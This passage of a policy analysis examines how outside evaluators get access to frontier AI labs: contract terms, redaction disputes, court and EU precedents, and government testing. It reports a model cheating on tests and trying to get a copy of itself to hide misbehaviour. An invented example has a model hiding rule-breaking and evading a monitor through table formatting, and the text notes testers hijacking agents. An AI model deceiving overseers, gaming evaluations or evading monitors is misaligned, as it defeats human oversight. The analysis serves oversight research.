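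The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied wrongdoing in their communication with METR. They also denied having leaked concerns to *The Information*, a technology news site, about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. Korbak said OpenAI had explained the firing orally, not in writing, and had cited how Korbak communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang said OpenAI had instead cited Wang's access to an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had granted that access for recruiting, and Wang had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

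Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and Korbak's account depends on a private conversation. The two accounts might be compatible, since a company could sincerely think an employee had broken its information rules while talking to an auditor, and the employee could sincerely think the job required that conversation. Under either account, other staff probably became more careful about what they told evaluators. The researchers said that colleagues were already afraid to speak up.

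The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would not have helped them, because its protection against retaliation covers only evaluators. For an evaluator to have candid conversations with a lab's employees, the employees need to feel safe too.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving external auditors much less access and a narrower scope. The first fear did not come true. OpenAI told AFP on 9 October that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, and METR was among those it chose. The second is harder to judge, because nobody outside the talks knows what OpenAI would have offered without the dismissals.

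### The November agreements, clause by clause

OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's pledge. It named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI grouped its rules for the assessments under six headings: scoping, the on-site environment, oversight and dispute resolution, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, and publication.

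Under the scoping terms, each evaluator has its own question and materials to match. The table is based on OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted by Mowshowitz, and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Question | Materials |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
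| METR | What misaligned behaviour arose in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed? | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour? | A handful of models with raw reasoning text, selected internal tests, many transcripts, and documents setting out the company's safety case |
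| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal during training, and how can OpenAI use this to correct problems? | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform |

METR's assessment covers reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at a task. METR may set its own priorities and revise its experiments, but only within the one training run and the agreed access. OpenAI said that it and METR "intend to conduct" this work. They had reached only preliminary agreement on a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

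Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the larger of the two pilots with published lengths. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests cannot provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. In the other pilot, Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

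Goodfire, by contrast, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, although it will publish some results. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The work is still a rare case of white-box access to a closed model. But OpenAI granted its deepest access for work done mainly for OpenAI, which is little evidence of whether it would give an independent critic the same access.

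For the on-site environment, OpenAI provides Transluce with devices, infrastructure, temporary workspace and computing power. Transluce accepts no other payment. It can run some of its own tools and tests on the available models. OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A lab can reasonably want to vet people who work on its premises, but an approval right could also let it keep out an evaluator's toughest investigator. Transluce's account mentions no one who could review a rejection other than OpenAI's own staff and board committee.

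The rules on employee discussions are probably the most restrictive part of the pilot. According to NPR, OpenAI has pre-approved certain employees to talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who is not on the list therefore cannot talk to Apollo privately about a concern with a model. This restriction came about six weeks after OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact, so it is likely to deter employees from raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list.

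Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless it establishes the fact independently or obtains an attestation, a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If it has no access to those logs, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers would presumably not learn that the system was off.

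Attestation is defensible because employees can be mistaken or out of date, and a formal statement commits the company in a way that an engineer's remark does not. But it lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm facts that may embarrass it. A rule that let the evaluator publish an employee's account as unconfirmed, with the company's reply beside it, would guard against mistakes without giving the company that power.

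OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Such a period usually bars someone from certain jobs for a set time after an assignment ends, and here it would address the labs' fear that evaluators could take secrets to a rival. A few months would be a modest burden, but a year or more could discourage skilled people from embedding, because many of their likely future employers are other labs or evaluators.

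### Publication, and the right to explain what is missing

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

In practice, "request" may differ little from the "right to redact" that Anthropic had over METR's November report, although it sounds weaker. Transluce treats redactions as a possible limit on the evidence it shares and does not claim a right to refuse them. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a lab that redacted as much as this clause allows could remove nearly all of the supporting detail.

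Apollo's terms look somewhat better. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can appeal to this principle, but it would be hard to enforce because an unfavourable finding usually rests on confidential evidence, so OpenAI could nearly always cite confidentiality.

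Transluce will be able to study at least one internal model but will publish only about released ones. This restriction is a significant problem because early access is a main reason to embed evaluators. The 2025 contracts similarly treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. The restriction may not apply equally to all evaluators, since one of Apollo's two planned public reports will cover internal deployment.

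The evaluators clearly won rights to disclose the limitations of their work. Apollo Research calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo may publish the conditions of its work, list the questions it could not assess, and report a refused attestation. It may also explain how redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to check them. Transluce goes further on one point and will publish which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined.

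This is a large change from the 2025 excerpts, under which even the terms of the agreement were confidential. It also gives OpenAI a reason to be generous, because each refusal may appear in a public report. But the pressure works only if readers care that OpenAI declined a request, and they will not know what the evaluator would have found. A disclosure in the final report also comes too late to make up for the weeks the evaluator worked without the data.

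### Who decides when they disagree

Transluce says it would first take a dispute over access, redactions or other conditions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate the dispute to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly.

Every person in this chain therefore belongs to OpenAI or its foundation. The committee is the best placed of them to be fair, because it oversees the company's management and does not have to defend its own decision. Transluce describes it as independent. Because the committee can see secret material, no new outsider needs access to it, which removes one of the labs' main objections to a third-party decision. However, Transluce has no say in who sits on the committee, and its members have a stake in the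 organisation whose conduct they would judge.

Transluce's account gives no deadline for any of these steps. In a six-week pilot, a week at each of three steps would take half the time. A delay in settling an access dispute helps the side that is content with the current access, which is nearly always the lab. A dispute over redactions can also delay the report, unless the publication terms let the evaluator release it after a fixed period.

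Transluce also does not describe any duty on the committee to issue a ruling, give reasons, or apply a particular standard. As a board committee, it can probably tell OpenAI's executives to change course, but the evaluator would have no contractual right to that correction. The process is an internal appeal rather than a binding determination. Because the agreement lets OpenAI decide whether to grant requests for more access, Transluce would also have difficulty arguing in court that a refusal broke the contract.

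An evaluator that loses a dispute with OpenAI can publish the refusal and explain its effect. It can also turn down the next assignment, which may matter to OpenAI because there are so few credible assessors. Its one private remedy is that the Safety and Security Committee receives Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. If Transluce discovers something alarming about an internal model, people with authority over the company will hear of it, though the public may not. This guards against executives burying a finding, but not against the board deciding to do nothing.

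### How the contracts compare with the pledges

The table sets September's promises and demands against the November terms. Where the evaluators' terms differ, it names the evaluator.

| Term | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", in Altman's pledge; equal to senior risk staff, in the AI Evaluator Forum letter | Selected models, records and tools; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
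| Talking to staff | Candid and one-on-one, in the letter | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking to others |
| Control of the report | "Editorial independence", in OpenAI's promise | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information |
| Explaining limits | Openness about access and terms, in the letter | Granted to Apollo and Transluce |
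| Reaching the board | Prompt and unfiltered, in the letter | Transluce can go directly to a board committee, which gets its unredacted findings |
| Settling disputes | No named decider in the letter | OpenAI's contact, then its executives and the board committee |

Almost nobody outside OpenAI thinks the contracts provide the access Altman pledged, and the evaluators who signed them don't think so either. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo said the terms of its pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

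One critic, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx argued that employees tell an outside evaluator what it is missing. An evaluator can request a document only if it knows or suspects that the document exists, and most employees learn about documents through casual conversation. Restricting conversation therefore also makes the formal right to request more access less useful.

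OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, a claim Mowshowitz considered plausible. But he noticed that the company did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, and took this as a sign that OpenAI might be backing away from it.

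There are better arguments for a limited pilot than the absence of standards. Apollo's four months are much longer than the three weeks or less that outside evaluators had with GPT-5.5 before its release. A narrow question can also be the right one, because METR can probably reach a firmer conclusion about a single training run, using checkpoints and monitoring records, than about everything OpenAI does. Neither side has much experience protecting secrets in this setting, and a leak from the first pilot would make every lab less willing to try a second. Mowshowitz criticized the access but thought OpenAI deserved credit for voluntarily inviting credible groups in.

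These arguments justify limiting access at first but not permanently, and the evaluators' accounts describe no obligation for OpenAI to widen it later. Some restrictions also have little to do with caution about a new arrangement. For example, requiring Apollo to tell OpenAI before it speaks to a worried employee protects few secrets that a confidentiality agreement wouldn't already protect. The pilot seems a reasonable first step on access to models and records, but a poor one on access to people.

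### The first dispute under the new terms

In early December, Apollo and OpenAI publicly disagreed about what their agreement covered. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

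OpenAI's November description leaves room for disagreement about how much access Apollo should get. It lists four claims for Apollo to assess, ranging from training to internal use, and divides the work into two stages. For the first stage, it promises "relevant" training data and "selected" models and checkpoints, but doesn't say who selects the models and checkpoints. Apollo could fairly say that nobody can assess four claims about the company's models from part of one model's training. OpenAI could reply that it never promised access to every model, and that the first stage was always going to be narrower than the whole.

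This is a dispute of rights, the easier kind for an outsider to settle. A neutral expert could read the full contract and determine within days which models and training stages the four claims require. Under the escalation process Transluce describes, the question goes instead to the company whose reading is being challenged, and then to its board committee.

Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result, according to EconoTimes. If OpenAI's reading stands, Apollo can say in its two reports which of the four claims it could not assess, but OpenAI will in effect have chosen those claims.

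## Confidentiality and publication: separating trade secrets from safety findings

Publication is probably the hardest of the four terms for an outsider to settle. A third party could rule on testing time without learning anything secret, and could order access to a model's activations without seeing them. But to decide whether a sentence in a report reveals a trade secret, it has to read the sentence and know the field well enough to tell what a competitor would gain from it. The lab must therefore trust one more outsider with the material it wants to protect. That material is often also the evidence for the safety finding, as Reuters' source pointed out in October. Publishing a secret by mistake also can't be undone, whereas a lab can withdraw access it should not have given.

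### Two ways to publish on the same model

On 26 June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that opened with a warning about its independence. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the post. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning text, a guide to running the model in OpenAI's Codex coding tool, and updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's spring pilot.

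METR's main conclusion depended partly on information from OpenAI. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, and METR did not consider any of its figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and would not fully automate AI research. METR also learned from OpenAI that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents.

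METR explained in a footnote that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI's reviewers would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions and no wording it considered important. METR still told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

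A reader can probably trust what the report contains. METR gave its assurance in a post that OpenAI had to approve, which weakens the assurance a little. But OpenAI let METR publish the footnote about OpenAI's power to block publication, which a company trying to manage the message would probably have cut first.

The approval right does more damage to what readers can infer when no report appears. Suppose a lab allows ten evaluations and two reach alarming conclusions. If the lab blocks those two, the public sees eight reassuring reports, all honest, and gets a false picture. Even an unused right has some of this effect, because outsiders cannot tell whether the lab has used it. METR's report on GPT-5 needed such approval, and METR noted that no other report on its website had. The condition applied again for GPT-5.6 Sol.

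By contrast, SecureBio, which also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before release, says it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate. The developer sees the report in advance and can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to redact, but has no authority to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio cuts anything, it tells readers whether the cuts materially affect its conclusions. It also discloses which versions of the model it tested, when it had access, and whether it received funding for the work.

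SecureBio withholds some material on its own initiative, because details of a biological test could help someone build a weapon. It decides what is too dangerous to publish by using a reference set of material that models should refuse to provide, by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or both. It does not name anyone to settle disagreements with a developer over whether a passage is confidential business information.

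SecureBio also has an easier job than METR in one respect, because much of its evidence comes from tests it runs itself, with some questions kept private even from developers. METR relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores and incident reports, and an embedded evaluator relies even more on the lab's records. Publication rules that work for test scores may therefore fail for internal records, where someone has to separate trade secrets from safety findings line by line.

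### How courts let opponents inspect an AI company's secrets

US courts routinely use protective orders to give litigants access to an opponent's confidential material. For example, authors and newspapers that sue AI companies for copyright infringement need to see how the companies trained their models, but the companies don't want to reveal their secrets to opponents. A protective order sets out who may see the material and what they may do with it, and the court can punish wilful violations as contempt.

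One such order is the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), which covers several authors' cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. The parties agreed on its terms, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang signed it in March 2025. It has three main tiers of confidentiality.

| Tier | What qualifies | Who on the other side may see it |
|---|---|---|
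| Confidential | Material that federal court rules protect | Lawyers, and staff and experts who need it for the case |
| Attorneys' eyes only | Extremely sensitive material, if disclosure would risk serious harm that no milder restriction could prevent | Outside lawyers, designated in-house lawyers and vetted experts |
| Source code | Code and detailed descriptions of algorithms that meet the same harm test | Outside lawyers and up to three vetted outside experts, on an offline computer |

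A company may mark only the part of a document whose disclosure would cause harm or break the law. It must also supply a copy for future public use with that part blacked out. The other side can challenge any marking at any time. The two sides then have seven days to discuss it, and if they still disagree, the judge decides.

A separate rule covers court filings, which the public can normally read. Whoever marked the material as confidential has five business days to explain why the court should seal it, and the order creates no presumption that the court will. This rule is the closest to a dispute over an evaluator's report because it concerns what the public may read, while the others mostly concern what the opponent may read.

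A company has good reason to use the strictest confidentiality label it can, because doing so has almost no downside for it. OpenAI had produced 26,971 documents by July 2025. In *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc* (2025), Wang estimated that about half were marked for attorneys' eyes only, if the rate the parties had reported earlier still held. Some of those markings may be justified, since the plaintiffs asked for sensitive documents. But half is a lot for a label meant for "extremely sensitive" material, and a lab that could redact freely would have the same incentive to overuse that right.

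The order also tries to keep outside experts from carrying secrets to a rival. Before an expert sees material in the two stricter tiers, the lawyers must check that the expert has not worked or consulted for a competitor, which the order defines as any company that develops AI products to sell or offer to the public. An expert who fails this check can still take part if the lawyers disclose the expert's name and the conflict, and the company does not ask the court to intervene within ten days. In AI evaluation, the check alone would exclude nearly everyone who knows the subject, including METR, which has worked with several labs. Disclosure followed by a short period for objections seems a better model.

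For the most sensitive material, inspectors have to travel to where the company keeps it. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge in California adopted a protocol both sides had agreed to in 2024, under which authors suing OpenAI would examine training data in a secure room on a computer isolated from the internet. The room was at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, and Futurism described this as the first time OpenAI had let an outside party view its training data.

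Anthropic agreed to similar rules in a lawsuit brought by a group of authors. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025), filed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, commits Anthropic to providing common data-analysis software and installing other tools on reasonable request. Inspectors may take notes but not copy the data into them. If they want a copy of a passage for a court filing, Anthropic has five business days to provide it or object. The sides must discuss any objection within three more business days, after which the inspectors can go to the judge.

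Anthropic may watch the inspectors only from outside the room and only to prevent unauthorised copying, and its lawyers should not review the inspectors' electronic notes. In the autumn talks, labs wanted their staff to watch embedded evaluators, and these limits would be a reasonable compromise. Someone checking for cameras from outside the room protects the lab's secrets without learning much about what the evaluator is looking for.

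Judges can also separate a secret from the evidence around it. The law firm Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a court order requiring OpenAI to give authors a complete training dataset called English Colang. The court sealed details such as the dataset's size and technical specifications, so competitors could not learn them from the public file.

The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT logs was about who chooses the evidence. The New York Times and other news organisations wanted the logs, which record users' conversations. OpenAI proposed to search them and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs, but Wang rejected this, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Logs unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When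 Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that Wang thought sufficient for users' privacy: a sample of 20 million logs out of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order.

When a lab selects the transcripts evaluators will see, even an honest lab will leave out records whose relevance it doesn't recognise. Evaluators can avoid this by drawing their own sample.

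*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical commentary on the ruling, argues that neither the anonymisation nor the protective order offers real protection. It points out that a little work can often connect supposedly anonymous records to the people behind them. This objection is weaker against the order, which at least makes misuse punishable. The objection is also a good reason for evaluators to leave customer data out of their demands, as the AI Evaluator Forum's letter does.

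Wang issued the main order in the logs dispute on 7 November 2025 and refused in December to reconsider it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). A district judge upheld the order in early January. The two months between that order and the judge's ruling were longer than Transluce's whole pilot at OpenAI. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

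If the parties disagree about whether a document is secret, a US judge can read it privately (in camera review). When there are too many documents or the subject is too technical, the court can appoint a special master, often a senior lawyer or a specialist, to review them and recommend rulings. A well-known weakness of private review is that a party who can't see a document can't argue properly about its contents. This matters much less in a dispute over redactions, because the evaluator wrote the disputed passage and already knows the secret. Both sides can argue about the exact words in front of a decider who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

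### How the EU lets a public authority decide

Plaintiffs get into the secure room because a lawsuit gives them a right to evidence. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a similar right without a lawsuit. They can request non-public data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study "systemic risks" such as illegal content or harm to elections. The Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator in the country where the platform is based (most often Ireland), sends the request and sets the conditions of access, so researchers do not have to bargain with the platform.

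The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) fills in the procedure. With the deadlines in the Act itself, the steps are as follows.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The coordinator decides whether to send the platform a "reasoned request" | 80 working days from the application, or longer with reasons |
| The platform may ask the coordinator to amend the request | 15 days |
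| The coordinator rules on the objection | 15 days |
| The platform may ask for mediation | 5 working days |
| The coordinator and the platform appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| The mediation ends | At most 40 working days |

According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a platform can object to a data request only if it does not have the data or if giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, "in particular trade secrets". A platform that objects must also propose another way to provide access.

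The coordinator then considers whether the platform has substantiated the vulnerability, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how far the planned access conditions already reduce that risk. It can consult experts who have no ties to either side. If the platform does not answer the coordinator's questions in time, the coordinator decides on the information it has. According to the regulation's preamble, commercial considerations are a reason to change how the researcher gets the data, for example by adding security requirements, rather than an automatic reason to refuse access.

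Mediation leaves the decision with the coordinator, which can decline to take part. The platform pays for the mediation, and if it fails, the coordinator's ruling stands. A platform can still go to court, but it may have to act quickly in Ireland. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* notes that tight time limits apply there to appeals against a request.

If every step takes the full time allowed, the process lasts about 33 weeks before any court case. Nearly half of that is the coordinator's initial review. A coordinator who declines mediation can settle the dispute with the platform within 30 days.

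Few researchers have used the procedure, and coordinators had approved no applications by mid-September 2026, according to notes on a conference talk from 16 September (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). Shortly before the system opened on 28 October 2025, 103 researchers surveyed by the Irish regulator expected to submit 602 applications in the first year (MHC, *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*). By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

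One team applied on the opening day and learned on 19 February that it had failed on five of seven points, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). The coordinator was not satisfied that the team had proved its status as vetted researchers, its independence from commercial interests or its ability to protect the data. The process ended there, before the platform had to respond. With no approved applications, platforms have had no reason to raise a trade-secret objection, so nobody knows how coordinators would rule on one. A scheme for AI evaluators could avoid much of this delay by vetting each organisation once, before any dispute arises.

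Article 40 will soon apply to an AI company. On 31 August, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). Researchers will then be able to request internal data on the risks ChatGPT poses in the EU.

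The regulation's examples of such data include results from pre-launch tests of new features, so researchers could perhaps obtain some safety test results. But the right is tied to the designated service, so it would be hard to apply to a model that OpenAI uses only internally. The process can also take 80 working days to produce a request, which is too slow for an evaluation before release.

### A redaction test

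A decider could combine these methods into a test with five parts, and apply it to each disputed passage separately.

1. Category of secret. The lab says whether the passage threatens intellectual property, security, personal or customer data, or public safety. "Non-public" is too broad to count as a category. Information that is already public does not qualify.
2. Burden. The lab has to show what harm these particular words would cause, how likely and severe it is, and why a smaller cut would not prevent it.
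3. Time limit. The lab has five business days to mark passages and give reasons, the two sides have three more to talk, and the decider then has five to rule. The passage stays out of the public report in the meantime. If the lab misses its deadline, the evaluator may publish.
4. Substitute wording. For every cut, the lab proposes a replacement that keeps the safety finding. The evaluator can reject wording it considers misleading, in which case the decider chooses the words.
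5. Note of the cut. The evaluator marks where it removed something, names the category, and tells readers whether its conclusion depends on the missing material.

The first two periods in the time limit come from the court documents in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Five days for a ruling is more ambitious and would require a decision-maker who already has clearance and technical knowledge. The rule on missed deadlines also needs an exception for public safety, so that instructions for an attack aren't published just because a lab responded late. SecureBio's practice of withholding dangerous details on its own initiative would cover this.

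Substitute wording works well when a general description can support the finding. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a test set about weapons. An evaluator can withhold the questions but describe how it created and validated them, and perhaps provide made-up samples.

The approach works less well when the finding consists of the secret details. METR's November estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is an example. In such cases, the decider can apply the EU's principle and change who sees the evidence. The Canadian guidance distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. The public could get the conclusion and a note that material was cut, while a government institute checks the full evidence. This is clearly second best, because most researchers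 still can't examine the evidence.

To see how the test works, take an invented finding about an invented lab. The evaluator's draft reads:

> At step 40,000 of training, the lab began deducting 0.3 points from the reward for every thousand tokens of reasoning text. The share of test tasks in which the model broke a rule and hid it then rose from 2 to 11 percent. The lab's monitor caught three in ten of these cases. It missed every case in which the model put its plan in a table.

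The lab asks the evaluator to delete the whole paragraph as non-public. It would probably succeed under a clause that let it redact anything non-public, but the five-part test requires it to justify removing each detail.

| Detail | The lab's reason | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The lab rewarded shorter reasoning | Intellectual property | Stays, because (in this example) other labs have published similar methods |
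| The training step and the size of the penalty | Intellectual property | Goes, because a rival could copy settings that took months to find |
| The rise from 2 to 11 percent | Damage to reputation | Stays, because embarrassment is not a category |
| The monitor caught three in ten cases | Security | Stays, because the figure does not show anyone how to evade the monitor |
| Plans in tables evaded the monitor | Security | Goes until the lab has fixed the flaw |

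The published paragraph would read:

> After the lab began rewarding shorter reasoning text, the share of test tasks in which the model hid that it had broken a rule rose from 2 to 11 percent. The lab's monitor caught three in ten of these cases, and one simple way of formatting a plan evaded it every time. We removed two details at the lab's request, one to protect intellectual property and one for security. Our conclusion does not depend on them, but other researchers cannot repeat the result exactly without the training settings.

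The monitor's success rate is the hardest item to decide. The lab could argue that attackers would learn from the figure that the monitor is worth attacking, and a decider with a security background might agree and replace "three in ten" with "fewer than half". Readers would lose some precision but would still learn that the monitor missed most of the cases.

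## What governments can request and what they can order

Someone has to apply a redaction test, and a lab that dislikes the result can ignore anyone without legal authority over it. Governments have that authority or could acquire it, but most of their work with frontier labs still depends on the labs' consent. The US and British governments test models under voluntary agreements, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary. Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model and fine a lab that refuses.

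### Testing by agreement

The US testing body is a small unit of the Commerce Department. It started as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in August 2024, covering major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on agreements with labs, because no statute lets it demand a model.

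Public descriptions of these agreements give few of the actual terms, but OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the testers received. The US centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities that at first looked useless to an attacker. The testers combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents and got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

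The British institute's testing was more in-depth. From May to August 2025, it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with meetings about once a week. It had access to helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the monitoring models' reasoning. OpenAI turned off some protections so that the testers could probe the others separately, and also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

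OpenAI can give testers months of access to models with safeguards turned off when it wants the results. It had good reason to want these results, since the testers had national security expertise that few private evaluators have, and their reports led to fixes. An evaluation of whether OpenAI's models deceive their developers is less comfortable for the company.

OpenAI's account mentions no procedure for disagreements. If a government tester asks for a helpful-only model and the lab refuses, the tester can only try to persuade the lab, test without one, or stop testing. The lab therefore decides, although it may hesitate to annoy a government that could later regulate it.

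President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept testing voluntary. According to Newsday (2026), it set up a framework for the government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, cites a consultant's account that Trump delayed signing the longer version after industry objections. A full month is about 21 working days, which would just meet the EU code's yardstick of 20, but a lab can offer less.

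Outsiders know little about the framework's other terms. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, writes that the White House reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August, and that it includes confidentiality terms and a classified threshold. In a coalition letter on 9 September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) was still asking Trump to publish the framework. The public therefore can't tell whether it includes a way to settle disputes over access.

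### Who the US testers answer to

A government tester is an attractive solution to the publication problem because it can read evidence that a lab won't show the public. But this works only if people trust the tester to report unwelcome results, and in the US that trust has become harder to justify.

Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the US centre for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The centre had no permanent leader. The government had fired one director within days of hiring them in April, and the successor resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Gizmodo had reported in June that the centre was expected to keep testing models internally but might not be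 able to share its findings with the public.

The White House's reasons may be practical. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by *The Information* that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. More money would help, since the centre's $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

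The critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. The reports do not show that it has done so, but outsiders can't check unpublished findings, and a centre that answers to the White House would be poorly placed to rule on what an independent evaluator may publish. The British institute's larger budget makes it a stronger candidate technically, though it still depends on labs for access.

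### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump announced a voluntary accord signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the US centre, did not sign.

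The accord originally had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review the company's compliance.

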